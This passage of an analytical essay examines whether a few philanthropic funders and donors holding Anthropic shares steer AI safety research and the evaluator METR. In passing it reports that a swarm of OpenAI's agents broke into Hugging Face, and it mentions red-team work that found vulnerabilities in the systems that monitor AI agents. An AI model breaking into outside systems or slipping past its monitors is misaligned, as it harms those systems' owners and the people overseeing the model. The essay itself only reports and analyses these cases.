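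The 83.1 per cent figure apparently leaves out mixed authors, who made up just over half of the 4,564 in the network, so the separation may be less complete than it suggests. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. If only pure authors count, these figures imply about 77 collaborations within ethics and 36 across the divide for every 100 within safety. That puts 177 of 213 collaborations within a camp, which matches the reported 83.1 per cent.

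Other measures in the paper show a real but smaller gap. Five steps through shared co-authors linked a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also emphasise that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the camps. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between safety and ethics.

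Roytburg and Miller did not look at who paid for the papers, and people with different training and worries would probably write together less often whoever funded them. The result matters here mainly because co-authors are a natural source of early criticism, and a safety specialist will get most of that criticism from people who share her starting point.

### Research, advocacy and written rules

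People who want AI regulation often complain that funders prefer research to politics. The most detailed version of this complaint comes from someone who ran an advocacy group in Washington and sought money from these funders. He counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and four academic types for every political one on the grantmaking teams. He thinks the second ratio helps explain the first, because grantmakers feel comfortable with work like their own. He also found almost nobody on those teams who had made grants outside effective altruism.

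He would like funders to publish written scoring rules. When he helped American counties choose homelessness programmes, the rules gave up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as promised. He says the large AI safety funders have no such rules for most governance grants, so applicants can't tell what counts as success, and a grantmaker's taste can decide who gets a grant without anyone noticing, including the grantmaker.

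Funders can count apartments, but he himself argues that AI governance gives them almost no feedback, since the disaster either happens or doesn't. A scoring rule would have to reward stand-ins such as meetings with officials or press citations, and the heart-drug researchers showed what can happen when a field measures what is convenient. The same grantmakers would presumably write the rules, too. Still, written rules would let outsiders see the grantmakers' preferences and dispute them, which is hard to do when grantmakers rely on a feeling.

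He was also an interested party, and the tilt has other causes. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, a forum post on gaps left by Open Philanthropy, points out that foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, even if their staff want to.

Coefficient Giving has been making its grantmaking less formal. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Its reason for moving quickly is that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which would make slow committees dangerous. But fast decisions also give colleagues less time to disagree.

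### From choosing projects to creating them

In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving says that most of the activities it would like to see have no significant project behind them, mainly because few promising people apply. It has therefore begun designing organisations and looking for people to run them. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for this work, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

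This is plainly agenda steering, and it is public and deliberate. A funder that chooses among applications can only select from other people's ideas, whereas one that recruits founders for its own ideas can add new ones. The outcome depends heavily on how good the funder's list of gaps is. The list includes software to protect AI models from theft and policy work in countries that other groups neglect, and neither seems self-serving.

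*Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety group that failed to get $1 million from Coefficient Giving, describing "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He thinks the field systematically produces too little of the work it most needs. But AI companies had meanwhile released features similar to his tools, so Coefficient Giving may have been right to decline. His account is good evidence of what it feels like to have one place to apply, but it does little to show that the decision was a mistake.

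A funder's choices can also affect the mix of topics researchers study. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024 found that 68 per cent went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI systems can do. The $28 million covers only recorded grants, and one year's spending can reflect a single call for proposals. The tests have had influence, though. Two that Open Philanthropy funded, Cybench and LAB-Bench, are now part of the checks that new models go through before release.

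### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. Out of 9,439 papers on generative AI, it examined 1,178 on safety and reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, namely alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) and testing, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. The study also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

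A company has an obvious reason to prefer the earlier stage. Alignment research can make a product better, while a study of addictive features might require the company to make it worse. But a company that sincerely feared losing control of its models would make the same choice, and so would one whose researchers found alignment more interesting. Philanthropists who worry about catastrophe also favour alignment and testing. Companies and donors with different motives can therefore push the field towards the same topics, and having both does little to widen the range of research.

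The gap after release is harder for other funders to fill, because the companies hold the data on how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to that data. They work for a project that campaigns for disclosure by AI companies, and one of them, Tim O'Reilly, is a publisher with reason to care about copyright. These interests do not affect their counts, but they may have affected which gaps the researchers thought worth naming.

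### When money left

AI safety suddenly lost a large donor in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund that February, and by August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. The fund had given the $32 million in about seven months, although *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at $32 million a year.

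Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety that year, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $12 million between them. Open Philanthropy's share of the total from these three funders and FTX's Future Fund was 62 per cent, which rises to 86 per cent without the Future Fund. Nobody at Open Philanthropy did anything to cause that increase. A court convicted FTX's founder of fraud, so he was not sincere in business, but we can't infer from that whether his fund's staff made their grants sincerely.

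In 2024 Good Ventures chose to stop funding several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported. These included research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and parts of the rationality community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking that many early AI safety researchers came from. The staff still thought some of these grants were good, so the withdrawal shows that Good Ventures has the final say.

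The abandoned areas attracted other funders. Longview set up a private fund for work on digital minds, though its web page is no longer live, and Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its interests. Lightcone, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, could no longer count on money from Good Ventures. In 2026 it started Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. The evaluators for Lightcone Commons include some of the rationality community's best-known writers, and Moskovitz is one of its donors. So two years after his foundation left, some of his money is reaching the field through people from the community it had stopped funding.

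A captured field might have recovered less well. But the survivors are easier to find than the people who gave up in 2024, who don't appear in a list of funders in 2026. The recovery also came while a lot of money was entering AI safety, so it doesn't show what would happen in a year with less funding.

### Complaints from neighbouring fields

In a 2021 paper, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. They argued that the field relied too much on one view of the future, and that a small, unrepresentative group was making judgements on behalf of everyone. Cremer later wrote that colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly from fear that donors would stop funding them or their institutions.

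Some readers replied that the paper's arguments were weak, which would explain a cool reception without any donor influence. Others said that the donors welcomed criticism and that the fear was mistaken. Both authors worked at institutes that had accepted money from the movement's donors, so to some extent those donors were already paying their critics. Cremer described a fear of punishment, which could keep people quiet even if it was groundless.

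Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, complained in 2019 about Open Philanthropy's arrival in her field. The funder was interested in global biological catastrophes, which she considered extremely unlikely. She argued that its large grants to a few groups were absorbing experienced researchers and narrowing the questions they asked, and that an organisation accountable to no government had gained influence faster than anybody could study its effects.

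Her critics answered that governments also steer research, and that voters who won't be alive in a century have little reason to fund protection against rare disasters. They also called it inconsistent to regret losing such clever researchers while assuming that money alone had changed their minds. One person who talked to biosecurity researchers found them pleased to have a new funder but wary of how suddenly the easiest work to fund had changed. Some established people had changed direction.

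Much of this disagreement was about risk. Lentzos had long argued that terrorists were unlikely to build sophisticated biological weapons. Coefficient Giving now cites a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that an AI system as good as top virologists at certain laboratory problems would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely in any given year. AI systems reached some of those abilities within months. That makes the funder's bet look better than it did in 2019, but Lentzos's complaint about accountability would stand even if Open Philanthropy had been right about everything.

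### The case for the funders

The strongest defence is that there was hardly a field to capture. By one estimate, the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that groups such as Redwood Research "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy. Governments have since set up institutes, but Berger says these have had trouble keeping staff.

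Kevles's objection to Forman is even stronger here, because in 2016 there was almost no other work on controlling advanced AI for alignment funding to displace. The objection weakens as the field grows. Coefficient Giving, with a billion dollars to spend in a year, can bid researchers away from other work, as Lentzos feared in biosecurity.

Its early bets were also unpopular. Berger recalls people asking why anyone would care about such a weird subject, and he thinks the bets have "aged really well". In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. A decade earlier, people who worried about AI systems getting out of control lost respect for it in most universities. There was also little funding for the work, so money can hardly explain why some people did it anyway.

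The agreement within the field may also have an innocent cause. If the evidence that AI is dangerous has become stronger, honest people will move towards that view, and a funder who held it early will find more researchers who share it. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount. Some of them may have reached the same conclusions independently, though donors who seek Coefficient Giving's advice are not a random sample of rich people.

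The funders have also tolerated a fair amount of dissent. Open Philanthropy offered prizes for arguments that might change its mind about AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports calls for speed limits and off-switches for AI, which parts of the industry detest. But in October 2026 the fund withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements, which it called "contrary to the values of SFF". The company that runs its grant rounds also says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Few people would object to refusing money to someone who advocates violence, but "coarsen" is vaguer, and an angry campaign against AI companies might or might not count.

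### Telling capture from good judgement

One funder's large share of the money, the friendships and the agreement among grantees would appear both in a captured field and in a new field whose founders had been right. The growth in grants also fits both explanations.

Evidence from people who don't depend on the funders separates the two better. OpenAI classified its own model GPT-5 as "High" risk for biological and chemical misuse, and it had little commercial reason to exaggerate, unless appearing dangerous helps sell a model. The break-in at Hugging Face would have happened regardless of who paid for AI safety research. Such evidence supports the belief that AI is risky, but it is much less useful for judging whether the funders chose the right projects, since people can be right about a risk and still fund the wrong work to reduce it.

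The delay over technical safety is evidence about projects. Coefficient Giving missed something, another fund paid for some of it, and Coefficient Giving changed its mind. In a thoroughly captured field, nobody would have been able to fund what Coefficient Giving had missed. But this is only one case, and it comes from Coefficient Giving's own account, which can't include mistakes it hasn't noticed.

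We could learn more by comparing funded applicants with similar ones who were turned down, and one small experiment has already produced a list of both. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for shares of a million dollars. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and 33 received money, which leaves at least 58 endorsed projects without a grant. The grants averaged only about $30,000, so any difference they made may be hard to detect, but someone could count what each group had done after five years.

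## AI safety evaluators and donors enriched by AI companies

Some of the richest donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies, and some of the groups they fund check those companies' claims about risk. These shares became much more valuable in November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The donors' position is like that of the plane-tree foundation's founder if she still owned shares in a fungicide company. A city would want advice from someone she didn't pay, even if she were entirely sincere about trees.

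### The new fortunes

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV values the pledges at $112 billion at the listing price. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at about $37.8 billion. They are not legally binding.

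Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also give a lot, and the company matches their gifts of shares with more shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, and that about half the staff take part in matching. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so for now this money can influence evaluators mainly because evaluators hope to receive it.

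In October Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund, a company it will wholly own and endow with 5 per cent of its shares, or $75 billion at the listing valuation. The fund will not use the shares to pay for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic named work on AI's effect on jobs as one possible use and said that much of its safety research would stay inside the company, so the fund may give little to outside evaluators.

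The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Earlier in 2026, investors valued the company at about $850 billion, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion.

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving guesses that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy between them, and thinks they might spend about 10 per cent of it a year. The political theorist Rob Reich replies that in earlier booms even wealthy people gave away only 1 or 1.5 per cent a year. Berger's rate would mean spending $40 billion a year, and Reich's at most $6 billion.

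Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that in 2025 they moved their stake into an unnamed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally.

### The allegation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. He gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and studies whether their developers could lose control of them.

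On 14 September the newsletter writer Kevin Bass (2026) published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. His argument was roughly this:

1. Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they are now worth more than $7 billion and make up most of the portfolio.
2. Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network of AI safety groups, which includes METR's funders.
3. If Anthropic failed, many of those funders would fail too, so METR can't afford to harm it.
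4. The same money supports the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI, and the fear this journalism spreads creates demand for evaluators.

Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for Congress to investigate. But Anthropic doesn't pay METR in any of these steps, so the phrase is at best figurative.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* says that the post drew nearly five million views and that Protos had not checked its claims. Moskovitz answered that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Berger wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. METR's published rules contradict the payroll claim. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by employees of the leading ones or at those employees' direction.

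### From the share price to the evaluator

Bass's argument is a chain, and some of its links have much better evidence than others.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic | Documented |
| Their stake is in a nonprofit | Stated by Moskovitz and a spokesperson |
| The nonprofit is Good Ventures | Suggested by Moskovitz's reply; its tax filing doesn't name Anthropic |
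| The stake was worth over $7 billion | Estimated, as an upper limit |
| It is most of Good Ventures' wealth | Alleged |
| Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money | Documented |
| Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Tarbell | Documented |
| METR depends on Good Ventures' money | Alleged |

Bass says the stake is worth more than $7.7 billion. Protos reports that Forbes put it at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May. A 0.8 per cent stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at that valuation, so Bass seems to have presented the maximum estimate as a minimum.

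His claim about the portfolio isn't quite right either. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets. If that total values the Anthropic stake at $500 million, as Forbes estimated in 2025, the other assets are worth $9.6 billion. Adding a stake of $7.7 billion makes Anthropic about 45 per cent of the portfolio. At the listing valuation, the same stake would be worth $12 billion, or about 56 per cent, so the claim may have become true two months after Bass made it. These estimates assume that Good Ventures holds the shares, that the stake is as large as it could be and that nothing else in the portfolio has changed.

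The evidence is weakest for the link to METR. METR's list of funders includes the Audacious Project (a group of donors organised by TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the British government's AI Security Institute and several individuals. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are not named, but the list also mentions "many others" and gives no amounts.

Bass's post doesn't mention a more plausible route. METR's list also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donors are Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic, so some of METR's income may come from people whose wealth includes Anthropic shares. METR is still far from dependent on them, since the fund is one of more than a dozen named sources and its donors don't choose the grants.

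Other groups have much closer ties to Coefficient Giving than METR does. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving granted Redwood Research $36,566,000 in November 2025 for work that includes "AI control", or keeping AI systems in check even if they are untrustworthy. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 alone in *Funders*. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its money as of 2025, though it says donors don't control its reporting. Bass's argument would have been much stronger if he had started with Redwood.

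Yet Redwood's best-known investigation, of the Hugging Face break-in, concerned OpenAI. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. (METR now lists him among its staff.) A donor with Anthropic shares has no financial reason to want Redwood to go easy on OpenAI, and might gain if Redwood were too harsh. The conflict of interest could therefore bias a report in either direction, depending on which company the report is about.

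### What the companies give METR directly

Some AI companies give METR valuable resources directly, without going through a donor. METR's *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that companies normally charge for. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

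SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

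The point about revocable access is stronger than anything in Bass's chain. Anthropic's September agreement gave METR eight weeks of access to employees and internal transcripts. If Anthropic disliked the result, it could decline to offer another eight weeks. A donor's displeasure might take years to affect METR's budget, if it ever did.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains that judging AI companies' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those companies, so METR has to compete with them for staff. That makes METR expensive to run, and since it can't take company money, it needs rich donors. In August METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million, but commitments often cover several years, so that figure may be far above what METR has available to spend in a year.

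METR's rule covers gifts made at the direction of an AI company's employee. That should include a gift from an Anthropic engineer who tells a donor-advised fund (an account for charitable giving) to give to METR. It is less clear whether the rule covers a gift from someone who left Anthropic last year and kept her shares, or an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose staff then choose METR. Longview Philanthropy runs such funds, and METR names them among its sources. These cases hardly mattered while the shares were hard to sell.

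### Does anyone profit personally?

Moskovitz says he doesn't personally profit from his Anthropic investment, and if a charitable foundation owns the shares, he can't simply take the money back. But he gains influence when Anthropic does well, because his foundation can fund more of what he believes in. For a sincere philanthropist, that might be a stronger temptation than more personal wealth.

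Anthropic's founders profit even if they keep their promise to give away 80 per cent, since the remaining 20 per cent is worth about $28 billion at the listing price. One of them, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. When Berger said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving, a commenter replied by pointing to this marriage. The marriage is a good reason for Coefficient Giving to explain how it handles the relationship, but it doesn't show that anyone at METR gains from Anthropic's success.

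The most direct test for METR's staff would be whether they own shares in AI companies. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that the staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

### Does an organisation's future income depend on the company?

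A donor's exposure to a company reaches an evaluator only in part. If the donor cuts all grants in proportion to its losses, then

share of income lost = share of budget from the donor × share of the donor's wealth in the company × fall in the share price

Suppose a foundation keeps 56 per cent of its wealth in Anthropic shares and supplies 30 per cent of an evaluator's budget. If the shares lose half their value, the evaluator loses about 8 per cent of its income (0.30 × 0.56 × 0.50). An evaluator funded entirely by gifts of Anthropic shares would lose half its income. So the dependence Bass describes is probably slight at METR today but could become severe at groups that accept the new money freely.

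TNW makes the related argument that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for examining AI just as the need for it grew. This would happen even if no one were biased. Coefficient Giving has so far relied mainly on a Facebook fortune, which partly protects its grantees from such a fall.

An evaluator whose funding depends on an AI company's share price still has little reason to protect that price. Suppose a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, or $15 billion. A 0.8 per cent stake would lose $120 million, and a foundation spending a tenth of its assets each year would have $12 million less to give across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals. The evaluator's portion of that loss would be trivial. It would lose far more if a donor who loved Anthropic thought the report was unfair and stopped giving. The motives to worry about are therefore loyalty and shared belief,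 as in Kwak's account of bank regulators.

### Has any finding changed?

Nobody has documented a case in which an evaluator altered a finding about Anthropic to please a donor, and Bass's post doesn't name one. His argument would also be hard to refute by pointing to evaluators' findings, because he could count both alarming and reassuring ones as a service to the company. Alarming findings would feed what he calls the "AI Doom Machine", and reassuring ones would protect Anthropic's share price.

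METR has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, which METR judged to provide little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

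METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR no longer objects to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still recommends a larger sample and better questions.

Such criticism shows that METR can embarrass Anthropic over its reasoning, which a thoroughly captured evaluator might avoid, but not that METR could say a profitable model was too dangerous to release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a later case in which METR questioned the methods of a risk report but still agreed that the risk was low. That conclusion may well have been right, but it was also the one least damaging to Anthropic.

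Comparing how METR treats rival companies would be more informative, and two of its projects are unusually similar. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Two projects are too few to measure favouritism, but more pairs like this would make it possible. Outside experts could read the reports with the companies' names removed, then judge which findings were more serious and whether METR's conclusions matched the findings.

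METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's work between October 2025 and early November 2026, and three of OpenAI's, not counting the Hugging Face investigation. METR has therefore had more opportunities to find fault with Anthropic, presumably because Anthropic has given it access more often, though a suspicious reader might see the difference as a sign of closeness.

### Whether the new donors will agree

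People who worry about the coming donations assume that Anthropic's employees will favour the same sort of group. For example, the essay that proposed the capacity test for capture argued in early 2026 that they will prefer evaluations and technical research that Anthropic can use, and neglect groups that want Anthropic to stop. This could happen without anyone planning it, because thousands of people can each give to work they sincerely admire.

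The essay argues that thousands of donors with different opinions can still tilt total giving if they agree enough, and that colleagues who share friends, information and financial advisers probably will. One of its readers added that Anthropic had already selected people who shared its outlook when it hired them. Some employees still dislike the company's policies, just as some employees of drug companies give money to the industry's critics.

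The evidence so far is thin. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, a small minority of the company's thousands, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice as many as from four rival AI companies combined. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's safety policy requires independent reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Someone will have to decide whether a reviewer whose donors are paid in Anthropic shares meets that condition.

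Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder that simply thought her campaign would fail would also have refused.

Coefficient Giving is the most likely place for Anthropic's donors to pool their money, but Berger expects its advice to guide well under half of the new money. About half of that money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which he says won't defer to Coefficient Giving at all. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith. Berger has a reason to play down his organisation's power, but also a reason to make it sound important to donors.

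The OpenAI Foundation's half limits what Anthropic's donors could do alone. A group funded by one company's shareholders might be glad to expose the other company's mistakes, much as rival sponsors contradicted each other in the drug trials Oostrom studied. But both companies would lose from a law that stopped anyone from training more powerful models, so their rivalry gives neither set of donors a reason to fund arguments for it.

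### Three predictions

The essay made three predictions for the next five years. Its author described them as rough indications rather than clean tests, and admitted having no current baseline for the first.

The first prediction is that money derived from Anthropic's shares will exceed 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. The funding in Manifund's table for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion. If other funding stayed the same, another $1.24 billion a year from Anthropic's shares would reach the threshold. If Anthropic's donors hold half of Berger's $400 billion and spend 10 per cent of their holdings a year, they would need to devote only about 6 per cent of their giving to AI safety to provide that amount. If they spend 1.5 per cent a year, Reich's figure, they would need to devote about 41 per cent.

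A proper baseline would also need a rule for counting money from donors whose wealth comes only partly from Anthropic. If all of Coefficient Giving's money counts as Anthropic-derived because some of it might be, the prediction came true before the listing. If only 45 per cent of it counts, the 2026 figure is about 24 per cent. Under either rule, the prediction is about how concentrated funding is, so it could come true even if the field remained fully able to criticise Anthropic.

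The second prediction is that groups whose published work recommends binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole. This comes closer to testing selection by funders. The test requires a list of such groups and their 2026 budgets, drawn up before anyone knows which ones prosper. But the category is too broad, because Anthropic itself drafted a bill to regulate advanced AI, so a group could recommend binding limits and still please donors enriched by Anthropic. Groups that want to stop Anthropic from training its next model would make a narrower category. Even then, slow growth could mean that donors doubted their tactics, so researchers would need to compare them with equally effective groups that are friendlier to the company.

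The third is that METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $17 million for METR through that project, and the commitments announced in August 2026 were about four times as large. These are promises rather than annual budgets, so the comparison is rough. The essay doesn't say which evaluators count as aligned with Anthropic, so METR has no comparison group yet.

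The exception also covers almost every case that could refute the prediction. METR refuses industry money, so if it grows quickly, the funding will almost certainly come from outside the industry and the prediction will survive. The essay treats METR as evidence that the system is still partly open, while Bass treats it as captured, so METR's success should be somewhat reassuring on the essay's view and more alarming on Bass's.

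The author would admit to being wrong if, after five years, more than half of AI safety funding came from outside the industry and organisations were producing findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic's operations. The author deserves credit for writing this down, but many outcomes would meet only one of the two conditions. Governments might ignore excellent, independently funded research, and the second condition would then fail for reasons unrelated to donors. Or Congress might cite an evaluator's report when passing a law that Anthropic had asked for. That law would constrain Anthropic's operations without showing that the evaluator could have told the company something it didn't want to hear.

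## What has been tried to limit funders' influence

Most remedies for funders' influence act on only one step of the process, so the plane-tree foundation could adopt one in good faith and still keep losing its soil scientists.

| Remedy | What it is meant to change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing who paid | How far readers trust a study | Which studies exist |
| Separating the payer from the chooser | The payer's power to pick researchers | The payer's say over broad priorities |
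| Drawing lots | Reviewers' taste in close decisions | Who passes the first check |
| Prizes for criticism | The lack of reward for disagreeing | Who has a long-term salary |
| Adding funders | Funding concentration | Advice that the funders share |

An organisation can also refuse money from the people it judges, as METR does with AI companies, but then it needs another donor.

### Telling readers who paid

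Journals make authors name their funders so that readers can allow for bias. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether doctors do this. The researchers invented three drugs and wrote summaries of imaginary trials, varying how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder. Of the 503 internal medicine specialists they approached, 269 each read three summaries.

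The doctors recognised good methods, but the funding source also affected their willingness to prescribe. If 50 in 100 would be willing to prescribe a drug when the summary named no funder, about 40 would be when it named a company. The gap between company and NIH trials was wider, about two to one, according to Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*.

Doctors trusted company-funded trials less whatever their design, and rated their methods as less rigorous even when the methods were the same. Kesselheim and his colleagues worried that such suspicion could keep good results from reaching patients. NEJM Clinician notes that the summaries of company-funded trials also declared the lead author's financial involvement with the company, so the doctors may have been reacting to that rather than to the funding.

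Other readers hardly react to a declaration of funding. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial. The 395 who completed the survey rated the summary's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it declared company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference well within chance. Yet the same psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a company can influence a study's results. They apparently believed this about research in general but didn't apply it to the study they were reading. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence of a large effect.

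### Advisers who disclose

Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the conflict of interest, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the guessers'. An experiment with house prices in Pittsburgh had much the same result.

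Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also do so because a warning seems to make bias more acceptable. In a follow-up study, participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had been told about the conflict first. A smaller group of advisers became more restrained after disclosing, because they thought an obvious exaggeration would fail.

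Sah (2023) reports in *The paradox of disclosure* that disclosure improved advice where professional norms put clients first and made it worse where they favoured profit. When Sah repeated the house-price experiment, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing, but there was little sign that disclosure changed the estimates of the people they advised.

*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that when advisers disclose a conflict of interest, people can feel more pressure to follow their advice even though they trust it less. In one experiment, participants chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Most advisers who stood to gain from the worse draw recommended it. Of the participants who received this advice, 52 per cent followed it without disclosure and 81 per cent followed it with disclosure. After disclosure,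 rejecting the advice would have openly denied the adviser his reward, and might have looked like an accusation. When participants learned of the conflict from somebody else, 52 per cent followed the advice, compared with 84 per cent when the adviser told them himself.

These experiments apply only partly to research. Readers don't feel rude for doubting a journal article, though an official may well feel rude for doubting a scientist in person. The advisers also knew that their advice was bad, whereas a fungus researcher who believes in the fungus is giving her real opinion, so declaring her grant would probably change her behaviour less.

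Disclosure works better when it leads people to avoid conflicts of interest so that they have nothing to declare. Sah reports that people are more likely to do this if they know when they accept the money that they will have to disclose it. But a soil or fungus researcher with only one possible funder can avoid the conflict only by leaving the field.

Disclosures could also help readers more if readers had an independent opinion for comparison. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, with both clearly labelled and the bias easy to see. A field with one dominant funder may have no unconflicted experts to give a second opinion.

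Even readers who make perfect use of funding disclosures can apply them only to studies that exist. If the newcomer to plane-tree research discounted each of her 300 fungus papers by a fifth, she would still have the equivalent of 240, against 20 on soil. She would not learn from any of them that ten other soil studies went unfunded. A funder could reveal more by publishing the proposals it rejected, if the applicants agreed, but this would still leave out studies by researchers who never applied.

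### Carmakers and the air

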